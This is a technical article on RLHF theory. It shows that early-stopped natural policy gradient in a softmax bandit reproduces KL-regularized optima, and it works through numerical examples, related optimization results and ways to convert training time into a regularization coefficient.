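# Early-stopped natural policy gradient and KL-regularized optima: when training time acts as a regularization coefficient

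## Background: rewards, KL-regularized objectives and the natural gradient

Early stopping and KL regularization both keep a language model close to where it started while reinforcement learning pushes it toward higher reward. Early stopping ends training, or selects a checkpoint, before the reward has converged. KL regularization subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's distribution over responses moves away from its initial distribution. In a simplified setting, early stopping with the natural policy gradient yields the same model as KL regularization.

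### From RLHF to a softmax bandit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that already writes passable answers. This model is the reference policy, π₀, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, here responses to a prompt. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, describe the usual two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, typically using data on which responses people prefer. They then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to change the policy so that its responses score higher. This second stage usually uses a policy gradient method, which samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For mathematics or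 code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model in this loop.

A language model writes one token at a time, but the score is for the whole response. It is therefore convenient to fix a single prompt and treat each complete response as one action, as Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, do. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, also give every response y a free parameter of its own, a logit θ(y), and turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

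π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

A one-step choice among finitely many actions is a bandit problem, and with this parameterization it is a softmax bandit. This bandit is small enough to solve exactly, but it doesn't resemble a real model, which has too many possible responses to list and weights that affect all of them at once.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best response, C, is therefore the least likely, and the expected reward at the start of training is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

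### The KL distance and the penalized objective

The expected reward of a policy is the average of the rewards, weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

E_π[r] = Σ π(y) r(y).

Nothing in this quantity refers to the reference policy. Its maximum in the example is 2, and the only way to get there is to answer C every time. If the rewards were exactly what the developers wanted, that would be fine. A learned reward is only a stand-in for quality, though, and a policy that chases it hard enough can get worse by the standard the developers care about. Hence the wish to stay near π₀, and the need for a measure of nearness. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

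KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

with natural logarithms throughout. The term inside the sum is the log-ratio of a response, the change in its log-probability since training began, and the KL distance is the average log-ratio over responses that the current policy would write. This makes it easy to estimate in practice: sample responses from the current model, score them under both models and subtract. The KL distance is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The word "distance" is loose, since swapping the two policies generally changes the number. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, keeps the name all the same, for the amount of movement that the optimization has spent.

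The KL-regularized objective puts the two quantities together:

J_β(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The KL coefficient β > 0 sets how much expected reward must increase to justify each additional unit of KL divergence.

### The optimum is a tilted reference policy

The objective J_β has a unique maximizer, and a short calculation finds it. Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

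π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_β(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and what remains is

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero at π = π_β and negative everywhere else, so π_β is the unique maximizer. The identity also shows that a policy π falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β KL(π‖π_β), as Zhang and Zhang note. A more common proof, which *EXACT* (2026) follows, uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one and gets uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

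At β = 1 the three responses in the example have unnormalized weights 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739, which sum to about 2.154. Dividing by the sum gives the optimum:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.297 |

The objective is log 2.154 ≈ 0.767 at the optimum and 0.5 at the reference policy, which has a lower expected reward but no KL penalty. The difference of about 0.267 is the KL distance from the reference policy to the optimum, as the identity implies. The distance in the other direction is 0.297, since KL is asymmetric. Always answering C would be worse than not training, because its reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.303 gives −0.303.

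A large β makes the exponents r/β small, so the optimum stays close to π₀. At β = 10, the probability of C is 0.116, up from 0.1, and the expected reward is only 0.546. With a small β, the response with the highest reward dominates. At β = 0.5, the probability of C is already 0.66, and it approaches one as β goes to zero. For any positive β, the optimum gives nonzero probability to exactly the responses that π₀ does, because the formula only rescales the probabilities in π₀.

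Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026) gives the general definition, in which any statistic of the outcome can replace the reward. The tilt strength, λ, multiplies the reward in the exponent, and at a KL-regularized optimum λ = 1/β. As λ increases from zero to infinity, the tilted policies trace a curve, called the tilting path, from the reference policy toward the policy that always gives the best response. With three responses, the possible policies fill a triangle, and the path is only a single curve through it.

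Everything so far concerns only the objective. Tan and Hong stress that the tilted form follows from optimality, whatever the optimization algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the formula is an idealized calculation over finitely many actions and that practical methods only approximate the optimum it describes. The policies a run passes through during training, however, depend on the type of gradient it follows.

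### Ordinary and natural gradients

The ordinary policy gradient asks how the expected reward changes when one logit changes and the others stay fixed. For a softmax policy the answer is a product, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive for the more general case of many successive decisions. In the bandit it reads

∂E_π[r] / ∂θ(y) = π(y) (r(y) − E_π[r]).

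The factor in parentheses is the advantage, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the current average. The average is 0.5 at the reference policy, so the three gradient entries are 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for C. B and C have equal entries even though C's advantage is three times as large, because C is a third as likely. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, its logit would barely have moved.

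Gradient ascent takes the direction that raises the reward fastest for a given length of step, but it measures that length in the parameters, and the choice of parameters is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose we rewrite the logit of C as ten times a new parameter. The available policies are the same, but an ordinary gradient step now moves C's logit a hundred times as far, because the slope in the new parameter is ten times steeper and each unit of change in that parameter moves the logit by ten units.

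What one would like to measure is how far the distribution moves. For a small change d in the logits,

KL(π_θ‖π_{θ+d}) ≈ ½ dᵀ F d,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average over responses of ∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes it as a measure of how sensitively the policy changes with its parameters. In the softmax bandit Wang and colleagues derive the explicit form F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. At the reference policy of the example this is

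| F | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| B | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

The diagonal entries show that equal changes to different logits can move the distribution by different amounts. Raising the logit of A by 0.1 moves it by a KL distance of about 0.0012, while the same change to the logit of C moves it by less than 0.0005. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

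The natural policy gradient replaces the length of the step in the parameters with this KL-based length. Among all small changes d with the same value of ½ dᵀFd, it picks the one that raises the expected reward most. The solution is to multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F, which gives the update

θ_new = θ + η F† ∇E_π[r],

where η is the step size. F has no true inverse here, since it sends the "add a constant to everything" direction to zero. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts F in all other directions and ignores that one. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) states the two properties that recommend the method: it achieves the largest gain for a given KL movement, and it does not depend on how one parameterizes the distribution. Rewriting C's logit as ten times something else makes no difference to the new policy.

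Multiplying the matrix above by the reward vector (0, 1, 2) gives (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15), the ordinary gradient again. Wang and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient of the expected reward is always F times the reward vector. The natural gradient divides out F, the factor that distorts the ordinary gradient.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the natural gradient to work by Amari in 1998, which Kakade extended to reinforcement learning in 2001. It also notes that a neural network's Fisher matrix is usually too large to compute, store and invert. Language-model training therefore uses methods such as PPO and GRPO. Wang and colleagues relate these methods to the natural gradient because they also limit how much the policy changes in each update, but they are not equivalent to it.

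The natural gradient and J_β use different KL distances. The natural gradient uses the distance between the policies just before and just after an update, while J_β uses the distance between the current policy and π₀, no matter how many updates separate them. Natural gradient ascent on the plain expected reward has no term that refers to π₀, so the reference policy enters only as the starting point of training.

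### Penalty or stopping time

There is no standard way to keep a model near its reference. The first paper to apply RLHF to language models, according to Lambert, set a target KL distance and used a controller that raised β when the policy drifted past the target and lowered it when the policy was closer than the target. Later recipes mostly use a small constant β, and many recent ones use no penalty. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI trains its recent Kimi models without a penalty or a reference policy. Lambert thinks recent recipes omit the penalty partly because checkable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than learned ones.

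Even in a run without a KL penalty, the KL distance from the starting model can be measured at every checkpoint. In one such run on a 7-billion-parameter model, which Lambert presents as healthy, the reward climbs over about a million sampled responses while the KL distance rises and then fluctuates. With β = 0, the objective does not penalize distance from the reference, so how far the model drifts depends on the learning dynamics and on when training stops.

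Whether early stopping gives the same control as a penalty depends on which policy the run has reached, not only on its KL distance from the reference. In the example, the policy with probabilities 0.242, 0.658 and 0.1 has the same KL distance as the β = 1 optimum, 0.297. But it differs from the reference only in moving probability from A to B, and its expected reward is 0.86, compared with 1.06 for the optimum. No policy at that distance can exceed 1.06, because it would then score higher on J₁ than the maximizer. If early stopping always produces a policy on the tilting path, choosing when to stop is equivalent to choosing β, and one run with saved checkpoints can replace a series of runs with different penalties. A stopped policy off the path has a lower expected reward than the penalized optimum at the same KL distance.

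## The exact result: every update lands on a KL-regularized optimum

In a softmax bandit, exact natural policy gradient that starts at the reference policy stays on the tilting path. For any step size η and every T ≥ 1, the policy after T updates maximizes J_β with β = 1/(ηT). A few lines of algebra on the logits prove this. A second proof, which treats training as continuous movement through the space of policies, is slightly longer but shows more clearly why the result fails for most other training problems.

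### The proof update by update

Since the ordinary gradient is the Fisher matrix F times the reward vector r, the natural gradient update is

θ_new = θ + η F†F r.

Because F† is the pseudoinverse of F, F†F removes the part of a vector v that F sends to zero and keeps the rest. The entries of Fv are π(y)(v(y) − E_π[v]). Softmax probabilities are always positive, so these entries are all zero only when v has the same value for every response. F†F r is therefore r minus the unweighted average of the rewards. In the example that average is 1, so F†F r = (−1, 0, 1). With η = 0.1, an update lowers A's logit by 0.1, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's by 0.1.

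The subtracted average makes no difference to a softmax policy, so the new policy is the one that adding ηr would have produced:

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, derive a more general bandit update, which reduces to this one when the regularization weight is zero.

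The increment ηr does not depend on the current policy. Under the ordinary gradient, C's logit moves slowly as long as C is rare. Here it gains 0.2 on A's logit at every update, whether C has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. After T updates the logits have therefore risen by ηT r, up to a constant. They started at log π₀, also up to a constant, so

π_T(y) = π₀(y) exp(ηT r(y)) / Z.

The optimum of J_β has the same form, with r(y)/β in the exponent. The two policies are equal when 1/β = ηT, so the tilt strength λ equals the training time ηT.

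In the example, the first update gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.569, 0.315 and 0.116, which is the optimum for β = 10. The tenth update gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, which is the β = 1 optimum from the earlier table. The twentieth reaches the optimum for β = 0.5.

The step size can be as large as one likes, even though the natural gradient comes from an approximation that is only good for small steps. This is because the tilting path is a straight line in the logits, pointing in the direction r, and every update moves along that line regardless of its size. A single update with η = 1 gives the same policy as ten updates with η = 0.1, but without the nine checkpoints in between. If the step size varies during training, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT.

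The proof does rely on four assumptions:

- The gradient is exact, so it takes in the reward and probability of every response instead of a sample.
- The reward stays fixed, which is why T increments add up to ηT r.
- Training starts at the reference policy, the same one that appears in the KL distance.
- Each response has its own free logit, so the logits can move in the direction r whatever the rewards are.

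The result does not assume concavity in the logits. Cen and colleagues note that even this one-step problem, with an entropy bonus added to the reward, is not concave in the logits, which normally makes it hard to predict where gradient ascent will go. But the expected reward is linear in the probabilities.

### The proof in continuous time

As the step size η shrinks toward zero with the training time t = ηT fixed, the updates approach a smooth curve of policies π_t, called a gradient flow, which follows the natural gradient at every moment.

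For a small change v in the probabilities, with entries that sum to zero, the KL distance between π and π + v is about ½ Σ v(y)²/π(y). The sum in this expression is the squared length of v in the Fisher–Rao metric, the Fisher information expressed in probabilities instead of logits. The weights 1/π(y) are also the second derivatives of the negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y), and the proof depends on this coincidence. The flow satisfies

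Σ v(y) (1/π_t(y)) dπ_t(y)/dt = Σ v(y) r(y)

for every v whose entries sum to zero. The factor (1/π_t) dπ_t/dt on the left is the time derivative of log π_t. The right side does not change with time at all. Integrating from 0 to t gives

Σ v(y) [log π_t(y) − log π₀(y)] = t Σ v(y) r(y).

Now take the regularized objective E_π[r] − (1/t) KL(π‖π₀). At its maximum, no small change v can improve it, which means that

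Σ v(y) r(y) = (1/t) Σ v(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

This is the same equation. Because the regularized objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, only one policy satisfies this equation, so π_t must be the optimum for β = 1/t.

Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) give this proof in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* and call the result the central path property. The name comes from optimization, where the central path is the curve of solutions to a regularized problem as the regularization weakens.

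The result predates RLHF and applies beyond policies. *Central paths, generalized proximal point methods, and Cauchy trajectories in Riemannian manifolds* (Iusem et al., 1999) proves that the central path and the gradient flow coincide for a class of problems that includes linear programs, which optimize a linear function under linear constraints. *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* (Alvarez, Bolte and Brahic, 2004) extends the study of these flows. In that version, the second derivatives of a convex function h define the metric, and the Bregman divergence of h is the penalty. The Bregman divergence from x₀ to x is the height of h at x above its tangent plane at x₀. When h is the negative entropy, the Bregman divergence between two policies is the KL divergence. The softmax bandit is a very simple linear program, since its only constraints are that probabilities are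 nonnegative and sum to one. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a version for sequential decisions.

The continuous proof also relies on the objective being linear. The integrated equation contains the average gradient over the whole run, while the condition for the regularized optimum contains only the gradient at the end point. These are equal for a linear objective because its gradient is constant. The gradient of a curved objective changes as the policy moves, so the average and final gradients usually differ, and the two paths separate.

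### Exponentiated gradient, mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader

Multiplying each probability by an exponential and renormalizing is a familiar algorithm under the name exponentiated gradient. It is a special case of mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent that measures the length of a step with a Bregman divergence of one's choice. With the KL distance as the divergence, the mirror descent update in the bandit is

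π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

Each natural gradient update is a KL-regularized optimum, with coefficient 1/η and the previous policy as its reference. With η = 0.1, each update's coefficient is 10. Solving ten of these problems in sequence, each with the previous solution as its reference, gives the same policy as solving one problem with coefficient 1 and reference π₀.

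Follow-the-regularized-leader, an algorithm from online learning, looks back to the starting point instead of the previous policy. At each step it adds up all the rewards so far and picks the policy that maximizes the total minus a fixed penalty for distance from the start:

π_T = the policy π that maximizes T E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀).

Dividing by T turns this into J_β with β = 1/(ηT). The coefficient falls as training goes on because the accumulated reward grows in proportion to T while the penalty stays the same. Follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent can differ in general, but they produce the same sequence of policies with the KL distance and a linear objective.

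*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) states the equivalence as a result about early stopping in prediction. A learner has d fixed predictors and chooses one at random, with probabilities it learns from data. The expected training loss is linear in those probabilities, as the expected reward is in the bandit. Paik and colleagues show that exponentiated gradient stopped after T steps gives the KL-regularized solution with coefficient 1/(ηT), and they use this to bound prediction error. Each predictor corresponds to a response, its negative training loss to the reward, and the prior over predictors to the reference policy.

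The same paper also studies a learner that averages the d predictors instead of drawing one at random. The algorithm is still exponentiated gradient, the explicit penalty is still the KL distance, and the weights still form a probability distribution. But the loss of an averaged prediction is generally a curved function of the weights, so the stopped and penalized solutions are no longer guaranteed to be equal. The general bound that Paik and colleagues derive compares the stopped solution with two regularized problems whose penalty factors differ by a ratio of 2d + 2, which makes the bound very loose when d is large. A refined bound reduces the ratio to the order of log d under mild conditions, and in experiments the stopped and penalized solutions were much closer than the general bound suggests.

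### Ridge regression, where the two paths are only close

The best-known example of early stopping as regularization is least-squares regression. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early behaves much like ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector. The bandit result has KL in place of squared length, and it is stronger because the match with the regularized optimum is exact rather than approximate.

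Consider one direction in parameter space, in which the loss is ½ s(θ − θ*)². Here θ* is the best value and s is the curvature. Gradient flow from zero reaches the fraction 1 − exp(−st) of θ* by time t. Ridge regression with penalty ½ βθ² reaches the fraction s/(s + β). Setting β = 1/t, as in the bandit, gives these values at t = 1:

| Curvature s | Gradient flow | Ridge with β = 1 | β that would match the flow |
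|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 0.16 |

For any one direction, some coefficient would give an exact match, but directions with different curvatures need different coefficients, so no single β reproduces the stopped solution in a regression problem with both curvatures. The bandit avoids this problem because it has no curvature. Unconstrained gradient descent on a linear loss also matches the corresponding squared-distance penalty exactly, so the squared length doesn't cause the mismatch in regression. The exact match depends on the loss being linear and the penalty belonging to the same geometry as the steps.

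Even when the two paths do not coincide, there are loose guarantees on how similar they are. For least squares, Paik and colleagues cite a result that gradient flow stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with coefficient 1/t. For smooth convex losses in general, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient descent and ridge-penalized solutions, viewed as vectors from the common starting point, are never more than 45 degrees apart, and that the first is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the second. These guarantees hold at every stopping time, but the distance between the paths can still be unbounded. Wu and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem with two data points in which the distance grows forever, no matter how one matches coefficients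 to stopping times. The growth is extremely slow, with a lower bound on the order of the logarithm of the logarithm of the parameter length.

Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, prove that a stopped path is often the exact solution path of some other penalty. They give a geometric condition that the path of any penalized problem must satisfy, and they show that a discrete optimization path that satisfies it solves a penalized problem for some convex penalty. That penalty may depend on the loss and on the path, but in the bandit the same penalty works for every reward function, and it is the one RLHF already uses.

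### Tilts add, so reference resets weaken the penalty

Since a tilt multiplies each probability by exp(λr(y)), tilting by λ₁ and then by λ₂ is the same as tilting once by λ₁ + λ₂. This also applies to reference resets, a training method that periodically replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. If each round of training reaches the optimum for coefficient β relative to the policy from the end of the previous round, it adds 1/β to the tilt strength. After k rounds the total is k/β, so the policy is the one that a single round with coefficient β/k would have reached from the original reference.

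In the example, one round at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.343. A second round at β = 1 raises it to 0.660, the same probability C has under the β = 0.5 optimum for the original reference. After ten rounds at β = 1, the effective coefficient is 0.1. If the coefficient changes from round to round, the reciprocals add. A round at β = 1 followed by one at β = 0.5 gives a total tilt strength of 1 + 2 = 3, equivalent to a single round at β = 1/3.

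Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the β/k rule for language-model training with resets, provided the earlier rounds converged. Alvarez and colleagues had earlier proved it for linear objectives in general, for a sequence of regularized problems in which each starts from the solution of the last. A constant β is therefore a poor guide to how far a model with regular resets can drift. Each round may stay close to its own reference, but the effective penalty for distance from the original model weakens with every reset, much as it does when training continues without an explicit penalty. Unpenalized natural gradient is the extreme case, with coefficient 1/η and a reset after every update.

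### When the reward changes during training

Developers sometimes change the reward partway through a run, for example because training has exposed a flaw in it. If update t uses the reward r_t, the logits accumulate η times the sum of the r_t, which equals ηT times their average. The final policy is therefore optimal for the time-averaged reward, again with β = 1/(ηT). If the step size varies, each reward is weighted by the step size of its update. The order of the rewards doesn't affect the final policy.

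The policy is still optimal for the average of the rewards it received when those rewards depend on what it did earlier, as they do if developers retrain a reward model on fresh responses. In that case, nobody can compute the average before the run ends.

Suppose the developers in the running example discover after ten updates that C does not deserve its high score, so they lower its reward from 2 to 0 and train for another ten updates. The average reward over the twenty updates is 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C.

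| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 updates with the original reward | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| After 10 more with the corrected reward | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
| After 20 updates with the corrected reward only | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 |

C ends up with about twice its original probability of 0.1, although A and C have the same corrected reward. Further training on that reward reduces C's probability only because B gains on both and eventually takes over. The odds of C relative to A stay at e², or about 7.4, times their value in the reference policy. Since training on the corrected reward can't undo this, the developers could go back to an earlier checkpoint or give C a negative reward for a while.

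### The limit is the reference policy restricted to the best responses

As the training time grows, the policy concentrates all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If there is only one, as in the running example, the limit doesn't depend on the reference policy. Two responses with equal rewards get the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities keeps its reference-policy value throughout training. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit is therefore the reference policy conditioned on that set of responses.

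If B also had a reward of 2, B and C would tie for best. Their reference probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so the policy would approach 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Always answering B or always answering C would earn the same reward, but with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 1.204 or 2.303, compared with 0.916 for the mixture. Alvarez and colleagues prove more generally that the flow of a linear objective converges to the optimal point nearest its start, as measured by the Bregman divergence. When a program marks answers as right or wrong, training therefore converges to the reference model's distribution over right answers. Exact natural gradient raises the total probability of right answers without changing their probabilities relative to each other.

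The policy approaches the limit quickly. Because π_t maximizes the regularized objective, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most KL(π*‖π₀)/t, where π* is any optimal policy. Müller and colleagues start from this bound and prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the geometry of the problem. In the running example, after 50 updates (t = 5), the bound is 0.46 and the actual shortfall is 0.020.

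### Adding a KL penalty changes the speed, not the path

When we add a KL penalty to the expected reward, the gradient of the new objective J_β with respect to the logits is F times the vector r − β log(π/π₀). The update works as before, with this vector in place of the reward. Each response's reward is reduced by β times its log-ratio, so the reduction is largest for the responses whose probabilities have grown most relative to π₀.

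Suppose the current policy is on the tilting path with tilt strength λ. Its log-ratios are λr up to a constant, so the vector becomes (1 − βλ)r, again up to a constant. This still points along r. The update therefore keeps the policy on the path and changes only the tilt strength:

λ_new = λ + η(1 − βλ) = (1 − ηβ)λ + η.

With β = 0 each update adds η, as before. With a positive β the increments shrink as λ grows, and they vanish at λ = 1/β, where the policy has reached the optimum of J_β. Starting from λ = 0, the tilt strength after T updates is

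λ_T = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^T) / β.

Cen and colleagues give the same recursion in multiplicative form for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They show that the error in the log-probabilities shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηβ)^T, up to a constant factor. Along the tilting path, this rate is exact because each update multiplies the remaining distance between λ and 1/β by 1 − ηβ.

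With β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each update closes 5% of the remaining distance to λ = 2:

| Updates | λ without a penalty | λ with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.99 |

The penalized run passes the β = 1 optimum (λ = 1) between updates 13 and 14, while the unpenalized run reaches it at update 10. Both runs follow the same curve, so they have the same expected reward at any given KL distance. Under these assumptions, a penalty gives no better tradeoff between reward and KL distance than early stopping.

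The table also shows that β equals a penalized run's effective coefficient only once the run has converged. If the developers stop after 10 updates, λ is 0.80 and the effective coefficient is 1/0.80, or about 1.25. This is two and a half times the value they set, because the penalty and the early stop both limit the tilt. When resets happen before convergence, each round adds a tilt strength of less than 1/β, so the effective coefficient after k incomplete rounds is higher than β/k.

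Step size matters more with a penalty than without one. At η = 1/β, a single update reaches the optimum, as Cen and colleagues point out. With larger steps, λ overshoots 1/β and oscillates around it. The oscillations shrink when η is below 2/β and grow when it is above. Even then, the policy stays on the same line in the logits, but λ can become negative, which favors the worst responses.

A penalty is most useful when something has pushed the policy off the path. Without one, any initial difference from the reference policy and the effect of any mistaken reward stay in the log-ratios permanently. With one, every update multiplies the old log-ratios by 1 − ηβ before adding the new reward. In the example with the corrected reward, C's excess log-odds over A stay at 2 in the unpenalized run, however long training continues. With β = 0.5, the excess would have reached only 1.61 by the time of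 the correction and fallen to 0.96 ten updates later. It would then keep halving every 13.5 updates.

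## Converting training time into a coefficient, a reward and a KL distance

The rule β = 1/(ηT) applies unchanged only if the step size is constant, the reward keeps its original scale and the objective has no KL penalty. Otherwise, a small correction gives the right coefficient, which determines the expected reward and the KL distance.

### From a training log to a coefficient

The conversion takes four steps:

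1. Add up the step sizes of all the updates so far. The sum is the training time t.
2. If training used c × r instead of the reward r, multiply t by c. The product is the tilt strength λ for the original reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.
3. If the training objective included a KL penalty with coefficient b, use λ = (c/b)(1 − P) instead, where P is the product of (1 − ηb) over all the updates. This extends the earlier recursion to varying step sizes and rescaled rewards.
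4. Take the reciprocal, β = 1/λ.

Suppose a run on the three-response example makes ten updates with η = 0.1 and ten more with η = 0.05. The training time is 1.5, so β is 0.67. If the code also doubles the rewards, λ is 3 and β is 0.33. If the objective then subtracts a penalty with b = 0.5 from the doubled rewards, λ is 2.14 and β is 0.47.

Doubling the reward scale halves the coefficient reached at a given time, so interpreting a step count requires both the step size and the reward scale. For example, changing the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4 raises the probability of C after ten updates at η = 0.1 from 0.34 to 0.66, and the KL distance from 0.297 to 1.061. Interpreting an explicit coefficient also requires the reward scale, because the coefficient is an amount of reward per unit of KL. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the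 usual values in RLHF, because its reward is a negative squared error of large magnitude.

A single factor c can correct only for multiplying the reward by a constant. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes rewards through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at high rewards, and needs a smaller KL coefficient to reach the same KL distance as with the raw reward. In the example, log(1/(1 + e⁻ʳ)) would shrink the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.38 and the gap between B and C from 1 to 0.19. The logits would then move in a different direction, along the tilting path of the transformed reward, and no c would convert one path into the other. Some algorithms also rescale rewards separately for each prompt, so each prompt has its own c.

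The optimizer can also cancel the scale factor. Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore expected rescaling to have little or no effect on the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, most of which had no KL penalty. For runs without a KL penalty, the second step would correct for a change that had little or no effect on the policy.

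If training has several stages with a reference reset between them, their tilt strengths add up. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a language model by comparing a run with resets at β = 0.3 to one without resets at β = 0.06. At 1,200 steps, where they expected the two to match, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, but the run with resets scored much higher on a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. Identical policies would have scored equally on both, so the runs had reached different policies. A matching reward confirms the conversion only if both policies are on the tilting path.

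### How reward and KL distance change along the path

Write R(λ) for the expected reward of the tilted policy π_λ, V(λ) for the variance of the reward under that policy, and Z(λ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(λr(y)) for the normalizing sum. Differentiating log Z gives Σ π₀(y) r(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z, which is R(λ). The derivative of each probability is therefore

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) (r(y) − R(λ)).

Responses with above-average rewards gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over the responses gives the change in expected reward:

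dR/dλ = Σ π_λ(y) r(y) (r(y) − R(λ)) = V(λ).

For the KL distance, note that the log-ratio of a response is λr(y) − log Z(λ). Its average under π_λ is KL = λR − log Z, and the derivative of this is R + λV − R, or

dKL/dλ = λ V(λ).

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove the same KL formula for policies tilted by a learned estimate of how good each action is. In the running example, the quantities are:

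| Updates | λ | β | Expected reward | Reward variance | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.617 | 0.297 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.387 | 1.061 |

The second ten updates add nearly as much reward as the first ten (0.52 compared with 0.56) but more than two and a half times as much KL.

With a small step size, each update raises the expected reward by about ηV, the step size times the reward variance. For the first update this gives 0.045, and the true increase is 0.046. The variance peaks around the ninth update, when A and C are equally likely, so the reward curve first steepens and then flattens even though the step size never changes. When nearly all the probability is on responses with similar rewards, training is slow even if the remaining responses are much better. Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025)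 proves that the ordinary policy gradient for language models vanishes when the reward variance is low.

Both derivatives are positive for λ > 0 unless every response has the same reward. The expected reward and the KL distance therefore rise throughout training, and any one of λ, R and KL determines the other two. The KL distance is bounded, and in the example it approaches log 10 ≈ 2.303, the value for always answering C.

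### The slope of reward against KL is β

Dividing the first derivative by the second cancels the variance:

dR/dKL = V/(λV) = 1/λ = β.

In a plot of expected reward against KL distance over training, the slope at any point is the coefficient for which the current policy is optimal. Between updates 10 and 11 of the example, the reward rises by 0.0614 and the KL distance by 0.0644. Their ratio, 0.95, lies between the coefficients at those two updates, 1 and 0.91. This calculation uses neither the step sizes nor the scale of the reward during training, provided one measures R on the original scale.

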